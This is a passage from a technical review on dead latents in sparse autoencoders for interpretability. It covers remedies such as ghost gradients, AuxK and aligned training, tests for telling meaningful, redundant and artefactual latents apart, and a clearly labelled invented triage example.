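The method soon became less important at Anthropic. The January note now carries a notice that the team's views have changed, and it refers readers to the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). That issue reports that several earlier improvements no longer helped noticeably after bug fixes and other changes to training. One of the bugs had marked every latent as dead early in training. Anthropic's recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because less than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training without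 them.

Ghost gradients also did not fix deaths caused by a large mean offset in tests by Simon and colleagues, though they partly prevented deaths from the sparsity penalty on some models. Simon and colleagues suspect that the gradient, which is proportional to $\exp(p_i)$, becomes tiny when scores are very negative. In Anthropic's version, step 3 would cancel this shrinkage if all dead latents had equally low scores, so the explanation fits best for latents with scores far below those of other dead latents. For example, a latent with a score of $-10$ has about $1/8{,}100$ of the weight of one at $-1$.

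### AuxK

Gao and colleagues use a related loss, AuxK, which a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread calls a variant of ghost gradients. Instead of all dead latents, it uses only the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the highest scores on the input, and it keeps the ReLU. Let $A(x)$ be that set. The dead latents try to reproduce the error that the live ones left:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in A(x)} \text{ReLU}(p_i)\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|e\|^2 + \beta\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2 .$$

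The usual weight is $\beta = 1/32$. Suppose three latents are dead, their scores on an input are 0.3, 0.1 and $-0.5$, and $k_{\text{aux}} = 2$. The first two contribute to $\hat{e}$ and receive gradients. The third receives none, and a larger $k_{\text{aux}}$ wouldn't help because the ReLU sets its contribution to zero. AuxK can therefore give a gradient to a dead latent only if the latent has a positive score on at least some inputs. It also requires an extra decoding step, and the researcher has to choose $\beta$, $k_{\text{aux}}$ and the window after which a latent counts as dead.

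In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported up to 90% dead latents without any remedy, but only 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. They used the AuxK auxiliary loss and also initialized each latent's encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, so the drop isn't due to AuxK alone. An earlier Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents had only 12 million alive.

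Later work shows that how well AuxK works depends on the network. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. On the worst of their other models, AuxK left at least 75% of latents dead. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without a remedy, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring.

The recovery experiments suggest that this is because the activations of live latents are falling when the score needed for the top $k$ collapses, and some drop below zero. Those latents become never-positive at the same time as outranked latents revive. The table gives the rise in never-positive latents during the collapse as a fraction of the fall in outranked ones.

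| $\gamma$ | Without AuxK | With AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 14 | 0.29 | about 0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| 30 | about 1 | about 1 |

At $\gamma = 30$ without AuxK, the outranked share fell by 32 percentage points and the never-positive share rose by 31, so the total share of dead latents hardly changed. The rise in never-positive latents explains how three quarters of the latents can be dead even though a mean offset makes at most half of them never-positive at the start.

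AuxK gives a gradient to latents that have positive scores but aren't selected. This helps keep their scores above zero during the collapse, which prevents new deaths at moderate $\gamma$. AuxK does not revive latents that were never positive, because they get no gradient from it and still depend on the bias. Simon and colleagues tested whether AuxK makes the bias learn faster and found nearly identical curves with and without it at five values of $\gamma$ from 8 to 50. At high $\gamma$, most never-positive latents were dead from the start, so AuxK has fewer deaths to prevent.

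High severity seems to make recovery with AuxK slow and unreliable, but not impossible. On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents to about the level reached with centring, but only after about 800,000 steps. With a dictionary of 8,192 latents at the same $\gamma$, more than 84% stayed dead with AuxK at all but the highest learning rate.

MacMillan and Ouellette used AuxK with $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$ on GraphCast, a weather model, and varied $k$ from 16 to 256 and the dictionary size from 2,048 to 16,384 latents. Autoencoders with smaller $k$ needed more data before 90% of their latents were alive. The amount of data needed followed roughly a power law in $k$, with a different offset for each dictionary size. Some of the sparsest autoencoders never reached 90%, even though 40 years of weather data supplied 2.39 billion vectors.

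The average firing rates make this plausible. With $k = 256$ and 2,048 latents, the average latent fires on 12.5% of inputs and learns from each one. With $k = 16$ and 16,384 latents, the average is 0.1%, so a newly revived latent has far fewer chances to be among the $k$ active latents and improve. MacMillan and Ouellette kept the learning rate, $\beta$ and $k_{\text{aux}}$ fixed and used each vector only once, and they suggest that other settings might improve the sparsest runs. Their formula also adds the shared bias $b$ to $\hat{e}$. If their code does the same, dead latents have to cancel $b$ before they can fit the error, which may have slowed recovery.

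### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung try to keep latents from dying by tying each encoder direction $w_i$ to its decoder direction $d_i$. For a single latent to reproduce the input $x = z\,d_i$ perfectly, its activation must be $z$. Without biases, this means $w_i \cdot (z\,d_i) = z$ and hence $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. They call this product the alignment score. In ordinary autoencoders, latents fall into two groups, one well aligned and the other with scores near zero.

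Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. It trains a free vector $a_i$ in place of the encoder direction and computes

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i .$$

For example, if $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.2, 0.5)$, the fraction is 0.8 and $w_i = (1, 0.5)$, so $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $d_i$ can still take any value, which lets a latent avoid responding to overlapping concepts. The method adds no loss term, no setting, and almost no computation.

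In ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training left about 20% of latents dead, while aligned training left almost none. Brzozowski and Chung found similar reductions in top-k autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and when they increased the training data from 50 million to 500 million tokens. Aligned training also worked when combined with a sparsity penalty that changes shape during training. That penalty alone left only about 73% of latents alive.

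Brzozowski and Chung argue that ordinary training can easily lower the sparsity penalty by switching a latent off. Their constraint makes this harder, since the encoder direction can't shrink to zero unless the decoder direction grows. However, an encoder bias of $-10$ in the example would still silence the latent on all inputs of moderate size and leave the alignment score at 1. A large mean offset could do the same. The latent would then get no gradient, because $a_i$ and $d_i$ affect the output only when it fires. Aligned training is therefore a way to prevent latents from dying, but it doesn't revive dead ones. The tests cover only language models, and Simon and colleagues found a low $\gamma$ in the Pythia family, so the method's effect on networks like AlphaFold3 is unknown.

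### What does a revived latent learn?

A latent stops counting as dead as soon as it fires once, whatever it fires on. AuxK and ghost gradients train dead latents to reproduce the error left by the live latents. That error may contain concepts the live latents missed, but Gao and colleagues suspect that some of it is unstructured noise, so a revived latent could learn either.

Better reconstruction doesn't show that revived latents help explain the network. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but the latents would not help explain the network. Anthropic's comparison of ghost gradients with resampling is slightly more informative because it held the number of live latents fixed. But both methods revive latents, so the result doesn't show how revived latents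 compare with those that never died.

The most detailed evidence on quality comes from centring, which prevents deaths instead of reversing them. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted the biological concepts captured and also scored each latent by how similar its most strongly activating inputs are according to a different model. Without centring, about 1,400 of 8,192 latents were alive, and the scores dropped to zero at about the 1,500th latent. With centring, nearly all were alive, but only about 5,000 had scores above zero. Centring therefore added thousands of latents with some consistent content, but also roughly 3,000 that fire without any consistent content this measure can detect.

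An autoencoder with fewer dead latents can be less useful, as another result from ESM3 shows. Normalising each activation vector to a fixed length reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer biological concepts than the one trained without normalisation.

The evidence for aligned training comes from measurements of whole dictionaries. Two aligned runs with different random seeds learned more similar latents than two ordinary runs did. Another test removes latents for an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On Pythia, aligned training did better on this test at every sparsity level. On Gemma, it did slightly worse than ordinary training when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token, and better when more were. These gains could come from the extra live latents, but they could equally come from better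 encoder directions in latents that would have stayed alive anyway.

No published test seems to have tracked revived latents individually and scored what they learned. One could record which latents are dead at some point during training, let AuxK revive them, and later compare them with latents that have the same activation frequency but never died. Removing each group in turn would show how much the reconstruction depends on it. On artificial data with known concepts, one could also check whether the revived latents match concepts that no other latent detects.

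## Telling meaningful, redundant and artefactual components apart

Knowing why a component is inactive isn't enough to tell whether it is meaningful, redundant or artefactual. A latent that the sparsity penalty made inactive may still correspond to a real concept. Barez and colleagues mention that a latent can also be inactive because other latents have already captured the common patterns. Such a latent may duplicate an active one or correspond to no particular concept.

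A dead component is meaningful if it stands for something the network represents or computes, and some realistic input would activate it. Activations on inputs with nothing in common would be evidence against this. A component is redundant if it could do a job that live components already do. If removing those live components doesn't make it take over, it probably isn't redundant. A component is artefactual if its weights come from their starting values or the course of training rather than from anything in the network. Finding the same component in runs with different starting weights is evidence against this. Two of these labels can apply at once, since a copy of a live component is redundant but may also represent a real concept.

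### Why removing a dead latent is uninformative

Researchers usually find out what a component does by removing it and watching the output. Removing a latent that the rule never selects on the sample changes nothing there, and all three verdicts predict this result:

$$P(\text{no change} \mid \text{meaningful}) = P(\text{no change} \mid \text{redundant}) = P(\text{no change} \mid \text{artefactual}) = 1 .$$

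By Bayes' rule, a result that is certain under every hypothesis doesn't change the odds between them, so deleting a component is uninformative if the output is certain to stay the same. Deleting experts from language models was informative only because the router had chosen many of them. Unlike an expert the router never chooses, a dead weight subcomponent still holds part of the matrix, so removing it can change the output.

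Other tests can give different results under the three verdicts. The table lists what to expect for a dead latent.

| Test | Meaningful | Redundant | Artefactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text, other kinds of text | fires on related inputs | silent, or fires where a live latent does | silent, or fires without a pattern |
| Distance from selection | far on most tokens, close on a few related ones | just behind the same live latent | far on every token |
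| Similarity to live latents | low | high | low |
| Similarity to starting weights | low | low | high, if training never moved it |
| Removing a live near-duplicate | no near-duplicate exists | takes its place | another latent takes its place |
| Retraining with other seeds | matches a live latent that the first run lacks | matches a live latent that the first run has | no match |
| Forcing it on | specific effect on the output | same effect as the live latent | same effect as a random direction |
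| Same method on a random network | fewer dead latents of this kind | fewer dead latents of this kind | about as many |

Each of these tests can mislead.

### More text, and text of other kinds

Counting over more text of the same kind only lowers the $3/N$ bound on a latent's frequency, so new kinds of text are usually more informative. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts specifically for each of 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on the text used by Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. In some of the model's autoencoders, up to 29% of latents were dead by that standard.

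A latent that never fires has no example inputs, so one study worked backwards from each latent's decoder direction. It multiplied the direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the latent would promote or suppress, and also forced the latent to activate to see which tokens' scores changed most. Google's Gemini then wrote 150 sentences for each latent from descriptions of these tokens, and a program made another 1,450 prompts by combining the tokens at random.

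Of the latents listed as dead, 491 on the residual stream (62%) and 85 on the MLPs (9.1%) activated on at least one prompt. (The 62% presumably leaves out some latents, since 491 is only 53% of 925, which is half of 1,850.) Many of the latents that a count on ordinary text had marked as dead can therefore fire on actual tokens.

It is less clear whether these latents are meaningful. In 423 of the 576 successes, the prompt was just the marker that opens a text followed by one token. Each document has only one position right after this marker, so a sample of running text could easily miss a latent that responds to a particular word there. But a latent that activates only when a word stands alone after the marker is a strange concept detector. Sentences written by Gemini activated only 70 latents, less than 4% of the sample, and these are better candidates for missed concepts. A useful control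 would test each latent on the prompts written for other latents. If those activated it just as often, its own tokens would have little to do with the result.

Firing on more text doesn't rule out an artefact either, as the occasional activations of dead latents in *SynthSAEBench* showed.

### How far the score falls short

A silent latent still has a score on every token, and the scores show how close it came to selection. Let $s(t)$ be the score it needs on token $t$, which is zero for ReLU, the learned threshold for JumpReLU, and the $k$th highest score for top-k. Its margin is

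$$m_i(t) = p_i(t) - s(t).$$

Suppose a latent has a margin of about $-3$ on most tokens but $-0.1$ on 40 tokens in passages about volcanoes. It may be a volcano detector that would activate on a slightly stronger example. If its margin is $-0.1$ whenever a certain live latent fires, it is more likely a redundant, weaker version of that latent. If its margin is near $-3$ on every token, the likely cause is a mean offset or a large negative bias.

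A latent can also come close to activating by chance. If its margins follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 million is typically about 5.2 standard deviations above the average. A much higher maximum suggests that the latent responds to something specific in the tokens that produce it. But some layers, including one in ESM3, have heavy tails in nearly every direction, so the maximum should be compared with those for random directions in the same layer.

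*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) used scores in a similar way to study latents that stop firing when a phrase becomes more specific. It compared prompts like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel" for 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, typically 20 to 60% of the latents that fired on the noun stopped firing when adjectives were added.

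They then divided the scores of the lost latents into near zero (between $-\theta$ and $\theta$) and strongly negative (below $-\theta$). In an autoencoder for Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. The input had mostly stopped pointing in these latents' directions, but it rarely pointed the opposite way. None of these latents was dead, since all of them fired on the shorter prompt, but dead latents can be divided the same way. A strongly negative score on every token best fits an artefact, while a score near zero is compatible with a meaningful, redundant or artefactual latent.

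For JumpReLU, Bolik and colleagues set the cut-off $\theta$ to the learned threshold. For other autoencoders they use 0.1, which they base on a rough geometric argument and call pragmatic. The cut-off can mislead because scores grow with the length of the activation vector. A latent almost perpendicular to a vector of length 100, with a cosine of $-0.01$, scores $-1$ and counts as strongly negative. Dividing by the length of the vector would avoid this. With top-k, a latent can also have a high positive score but not be selected, so it fits neither class. The margin $m_i$ covers that case.

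### Comparing weights

A latent that training never moved can be identified from its weights. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), each latent's encoder and decoder directions started identical. After training, the latents whose two directions were still very similar were almost exactly the dead ones. Researchers who saved the starting weights can also compare them directly with the final ones.

An unmoved latent is almost certainly an artefact, because its direction is random. Even the closest of thousands of random directions would be a poor match for any given concept. A latent that has moved is harder to classify. It may have learned something before it died, or AuxK may have moved it without making it useful. Comparing encoder with decoder does not work in autoencoders that force the two to be equal, because every latent then looks unmoved.

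A dead latent's similarity to a live one suggests redundancy only if both their encoder and decoder directions match. The encoder direction largely determines which inputs activate a latent, and the decoder direction determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Latents that share only a decoder direction may add the same thing in different contexts, while those that share only an encoder direction respond to the same inputs but add different things.

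### Removing a live near-duplicate

For top-k autoencoders, redundancy has a more direct test:

1. Find a live latent J whose encoder and decoder directions nearly match those of the dead latent I.
2. On the tokens where J fires, remove J before the selection rule runs.
3. Apply the rule again and count how often it selects I.
4. Check how much of the extra reconstruction error I repairs.

Suppose $k = 2$ and the highest scores on a token are 2.0 for J, 1.5 for L, 1.4 for I and 0.9 for M. The rule selects J and L. If J is removed, the rule selects L and I, and the reconstruction hardly changes if component I adds nearly the same output as J did.

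With top-k, removing any selected latent frees a place, which another latent with a positive score usually fills. If a dead latent I is selected when a live latent J is removed, that is evidence of redundancy only if it happens more often than when unrelated latents that fire as often as J are removed. J may also have other live copies, which would be selected before I, so the test has to remove J and all of these copies at once.

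Removing a live component to see whether a dead one replaces it cannot work as a test with ReLU or JumpReLU. The dead component's score depends only on the input and its own weights, so removing the live one never activates it. Training for longer without the live component wouldn't help much either, because the dead one still gets no gradient of its own. The alternative is to activate the dead component manually wherever the live one used to fire and measure how much of the error this repairs. This step is unnecessary for weight subcomponents, because a dead subcomponent is already part of the matrix and replaces its live counterpart as soon as that is removed.

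No published work seems to have used this test on dead latents. The nearest evidence comes from Simon and colleagues, who observed outranked latents reviving. This shows that competition had kept those latents inactive, but they may have represented something quite different from the latents that outranked them.

### Retraining with other seeds

Training the autoencoder again from different random starting weights helps to show whether a latent's direction comes from the network or from chance. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should make this check routine. It pairs the latents from two runs and averages the similarity of the pairs. On artificial data with known concepts, this average reliably indicated how well the autoencoders had recovered those concepts. On language models, latents that matched more closely across runs also had explanations that were closer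 in meaning.

Dead latents need a separate comparison, because an average over the whole dictionary gives little information about them. The best evidence that a dead latent is meaningful would be a close match with a live latent in another run, provided that no live latent in the first run resembles it. The first run would then probably have missed a concept that the other found. It is also useful to change the training method instead of the seed. In *SynthSAEBench*, an auxiliary loss adapted to Matryoshka autoencoders left fewer dead latents than the ordinary version on the same data, so the training method had caused at least some of the deaths.

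However, a direction can recur without being meaningful. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs and formed a separate cluster in the frequency histogram, though none seemed to be dead. In the comparable autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues, only 7% of the latents were in such a cluster and 4% were dead.

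Nearly all the latents in the cluster had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average. On one input, 95% of the latents in the cluster fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common. When Nanda trained another autoencoder with a different seed, it had a cluster with almost the same average encoder direction (a cosine similarity of 0.96).

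Nanda could not work out what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most strongly had no clear pattern, and small edits that seemed irrelevant to their meaning lowered the activation. The direction was not concentrated in a few neurons and was unrelated to the average activation or to unusually long activation vectors. A new autoencoder whose weights were forced to be perpendicular to the direction still produced a cluster, with a different shared direction.

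A commenter on the post suggested that these latents were still dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a latent with no useful role to fire as little as possible, which means choosing its encoder weights $w$ to make

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\big]$$

as small as possible. Geometrically, the latent needs a plane with almost all the data on its inactive side. Every dying latent has the same goal, so they could all arrive at the same direction, whatever the seed. The few inputs beyond the plane need have nothing in common, which would explain why nobody could interpret them. If the best direction is forbidden, the latents can move to another. Nothing in this process gives their decoder directions a reason to agree.

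The account also predicts that the latents fire more and more rarely, but Nanda saw their frequencies rise after about 1.6 billion training tokens. By 2 billion, most were between about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Latents that are shutting down would also be expected to have unusually negative biases, and the cluster didn't. But the training setup makes both observations hard to interpret. Nanda reset every latent with a frequency below $10^{-5}$ at regular intervals, so latents could not die undisturbed, and a bug let the lengths of the decoder directions drift away from one. Nanda found the commenter's account persuasive but still thought that an artefact should not recur across seeds.

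That objection rules out leftover starting weights, which differ between runs. It doesn't rule out an artefact of training, because both runs applied the same loss to the same activations. Because these latents do fire, removing them can show whether they matter. They make up 60% of the dictionary, yet removing them lowered the autoencoder's score for preserving the model's predictions only from 92% to 91%. The direction may reflect something real about how the activations are distributed, but nothing suggests that the latents represent thousands of separate concepts.

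### Forcing the component on

Researchers can also bypass the selection rule by adding $a\,d_i$ to the network's activations for some strength $a$. If the latent is meaningful, this should change the output in a specific way, such as making the model write about ships.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a test. They forced a latent on at every token while the model continued three open-ended prompts at each of four strengths, and did the same for two random latents. They set the strengths so that each latent changed the model's predictions by about the same amount. A second language model then read a description of the first latent and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. They report that the dead latents they revived were often easy to describe and that the descriptions often passed.

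This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the descriptions were derived from the outputs. If a decoder direction promotes words about ships, the description will mention ships, and forcing the latent on will produce those words. Passing the test shows that the direction has a consistent effect, but not that the network ever uses it. The test also doesn't use the encoder, so a latent with a sensible decoder direction and a useless encoder direction would pass.

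Random directions are therefore a better comparison than other latents. Any direction changes the output if $a$ is large enough, and even a random one promotes some tokens more than others. A weak effect isn't conclusive either. Descriptions of live latents passed up to about 66% of the time for the residual stream but only 45 to 50% for the MLPs, perhaps because a single MLP changes the residual stream only a little.

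### Comparing whole networks

Training the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights shows how many latents die when the network has learned nothing. If about the same share die with the trained network, the concepts it has learned can hardly explain the dead latents. This comparison covers the dictionary as a whole, so it can't identify which latents are artefacts.

A copy of the network with random weights is an imperfect control because its activations may have a smaller mean than the trained network's or vary in more directions, and either difference would reduce the number of dead latents. Its activations also still depend on the identity of each input token, so some of its latents will look meaningful. Artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution are a closer control, since they can match the mean and covariance of the real activations but contain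 no concepts.

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) compared the number of live latents across trained networks and took it as a sign of how many concepts each network needs. DuPlessie trained 24 small deep Q-networks, which learn by trial and error to estimate how many points each move will eventually earn, to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. For each network, DuPlessie trained a top-k autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k = 50$ on a layer of 512 neurons. Over 2,500 games, about 70 to 85% of the latents never fired.

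The networks that played best tended to have a moderate number of live latents, and those with very few or very many played worse. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points explained a third of the variation in score ($R^2 = 0.332$, $p = 0.0146$). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be finding roughly the number of concepts the game requires, so that more live latents would add nothing.

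One latent, which fires on 0.56% of frames, sometimes steers the player towards a power-up in a corner and sometimes towards a ghost that can be eaten. This puzzles DuPlessie, because the autoencoder had more than 1,400 dead latents and could have used a separate one for each. But dead latents get no gradient, and DuPlessie describes no remedy such as AuxK or resampling, so they were probably never available. With 70 to 85% of latents dead, the live ones must also fire often, on 8 to 16% of frames on average, and DuPlessie considers latents that fire on more than roughly 10% unlikely to be interpretable.

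The link with playing strength could have other causes. DuPlessie counted live latents on frames from each network's own games, and a weak player that loses early encounters fewer kinds of situation, so fewer latents fire. Running all 24 networks on the same recorded frames would remove this difference. The layer also ends in a ReLU, so its activations are never negative and their mean may be large compared with their variation. If that ratio differs between networks, so will the number of latents that are dead from the start. A sample of 24 networks is too small to separate these possibilities.

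### Scoring rare components

Once a supposedly dead component has fired on new data, researchers can check whether its activations make sense. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used an intruder test to compare ways of decomposing weights. A language model reads four passages on which a component fires and one on which a different component fires, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Each component gets ten trials and needs at least five passages.

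With only five passages, there are five ways to choose four of them, so the ten trials repeat much the same material. If the passages come from one document, the judge can spot the intruder by its subject without knowing what the component does. A judge that guesses gets at least five of ten independent trials right 3.3% of the time, so about 30 of 900 meaningless components would reach that score by chance.

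The difficulty also depends on how often the intruder's component fires. A component that fires on 5% of tokens tends to supply an ordinary passage, which stands out among four passages with a rare subject. Cao and colleagues therefore choose intruders from components with similar firing frequencies, but they allow a difference of 5 percentage points, so the intruder for a component that fires on 0.01% of tokens can come from one that fires 500 times as often. A limit on the ratio, such as a factor of two, would match rare components properly. The live components used as a benchmark should also have matching frequencies, because otherwise a low score may reflect rarity alone.

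A latent that rarely fires can still score well, as the radiology model's latent for a raised hemidiaphragm did. DuPlessie treats latents that fire on less than 0.1% of inputs as unlikely to be interpretable, and that rule would have discarded this one.

Redundancy needs a separate measure because copies barely lower the intruder score. If 1,000 components consist of 100 groups of ten copies, only 100 are distinct, but a random intruder comes from the same group as the component being tested less than 1% of the time. Cao and colleagues therefore also measure overlap, by dividing the number of different tokens on which two components both fire by the number on which at least one does. Low overlap doesn't make components interpretable, however. On one weight matrix of GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues' method and the adversarial method of Bushnaq and colleagues both had an average overlap of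 0.01, but their intruder scores were 0.68 and 0.37, respectively.

The overlap measurement covers only components with activation frequencies between 0.005% and 0.1%, which leaves out the rarest. It would miss part of Nanda's cluster, whose latents had nearly the same encoder direction. For rare components, comparing encoder directions may be a better check, since it requires no activations.

### A constructed triage

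This example and its counts are invented. A top-k autoencoder with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents has 900 latents that never activate on 10 million tokens of web text. The researchers saved its initial weights and trained two more autoencoders with different seeds.

They run another 100 million tokens of new text, including computer code, conversations and several languages. This activates 120 of the 900 latents. Of these, 40 fire fewer than 20 times, too few to score. They run an intruder test on the other 80, using passages from different documents and intruders within a factor of two in frequency. Fifty latents pass with at least five of ten trials correct, though two or three of them could have passed by luck. Twelve of the 50 fire on nearly the same tokens as a live latent and count as redundant, which leaves 38 as meaningful. Of the 30 that fail, 22 share almost one encoder direction, as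 in Nanda's cluster, and count as artefacts. The other eight are undecided, because failing to find a pattern doesn't show that none exists.

Of the 780 latents that are still silent, 460 have hardly moved from their starting directions, and the researchers count these as artefacts. As a check, they train the same autoencoder on random normal vectors with the same mean and covariance as the original data, and 440 latents never move either. The mean and covariance alone could therefore explain nearly all of the 460.

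Of the remaining 320 latents, 110 closely match a live latent in both encoder and decoder direction. When the researchers remove the live latent, 70 of the 110 activate on most of its tokens and correct most of the resulting error. These 70 count as redundant because they do this far more often than when the researchers remove unrelated latents. The other 40 remain under consideration.

That leaves 250 dead latents. Of these, 35 match a live latent in both of the new autoencoders, which were trained from other seeds, and those live latents have no live counterpart in the first autoencoder. When forced on, 20 of the 35 have the same specific effect as their matches, and random directions don't have this effect. The matches for these 20 also fire on inputs with a clear common subject. These 20 count as meaningful and the other 15 as undecided. Of the remaining 215, 90 share one encoder direction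 and have strongly negative scores on every token, which suggests that training made them inactive. The other 125 give no clear result on any test.

| Verdict | Latents | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 58 | 38 score well on new text; 20 match live latents in other runs |
| Redundant | 82 | 70 replace a live latent; 12 fire on the same tokens as one |
| Artefactual | 572 | 460 never moved; 112 share an encoder direction with many others |
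| Undecided | 188 | 125 with no clear result; 40 with too few activations; 15 with a match but no specific effect; 8 with no visible pattern |
| **Total** | **900** | |

The meaningful share is 6% if none of the undecided latents are meaningful and 27% if all of them are. More text could settle many of the 40 that fired too rarely to score, but the other 125 may stay undecided however much text is used.

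The verdicts also apply only to the latents as this training run left them. The 460 that never moved represent nothing, but they might have represented something in a better run. On ESM3, for instance, mean-centring kept such latents alive, and the autoencoder captured many more biological concepts.
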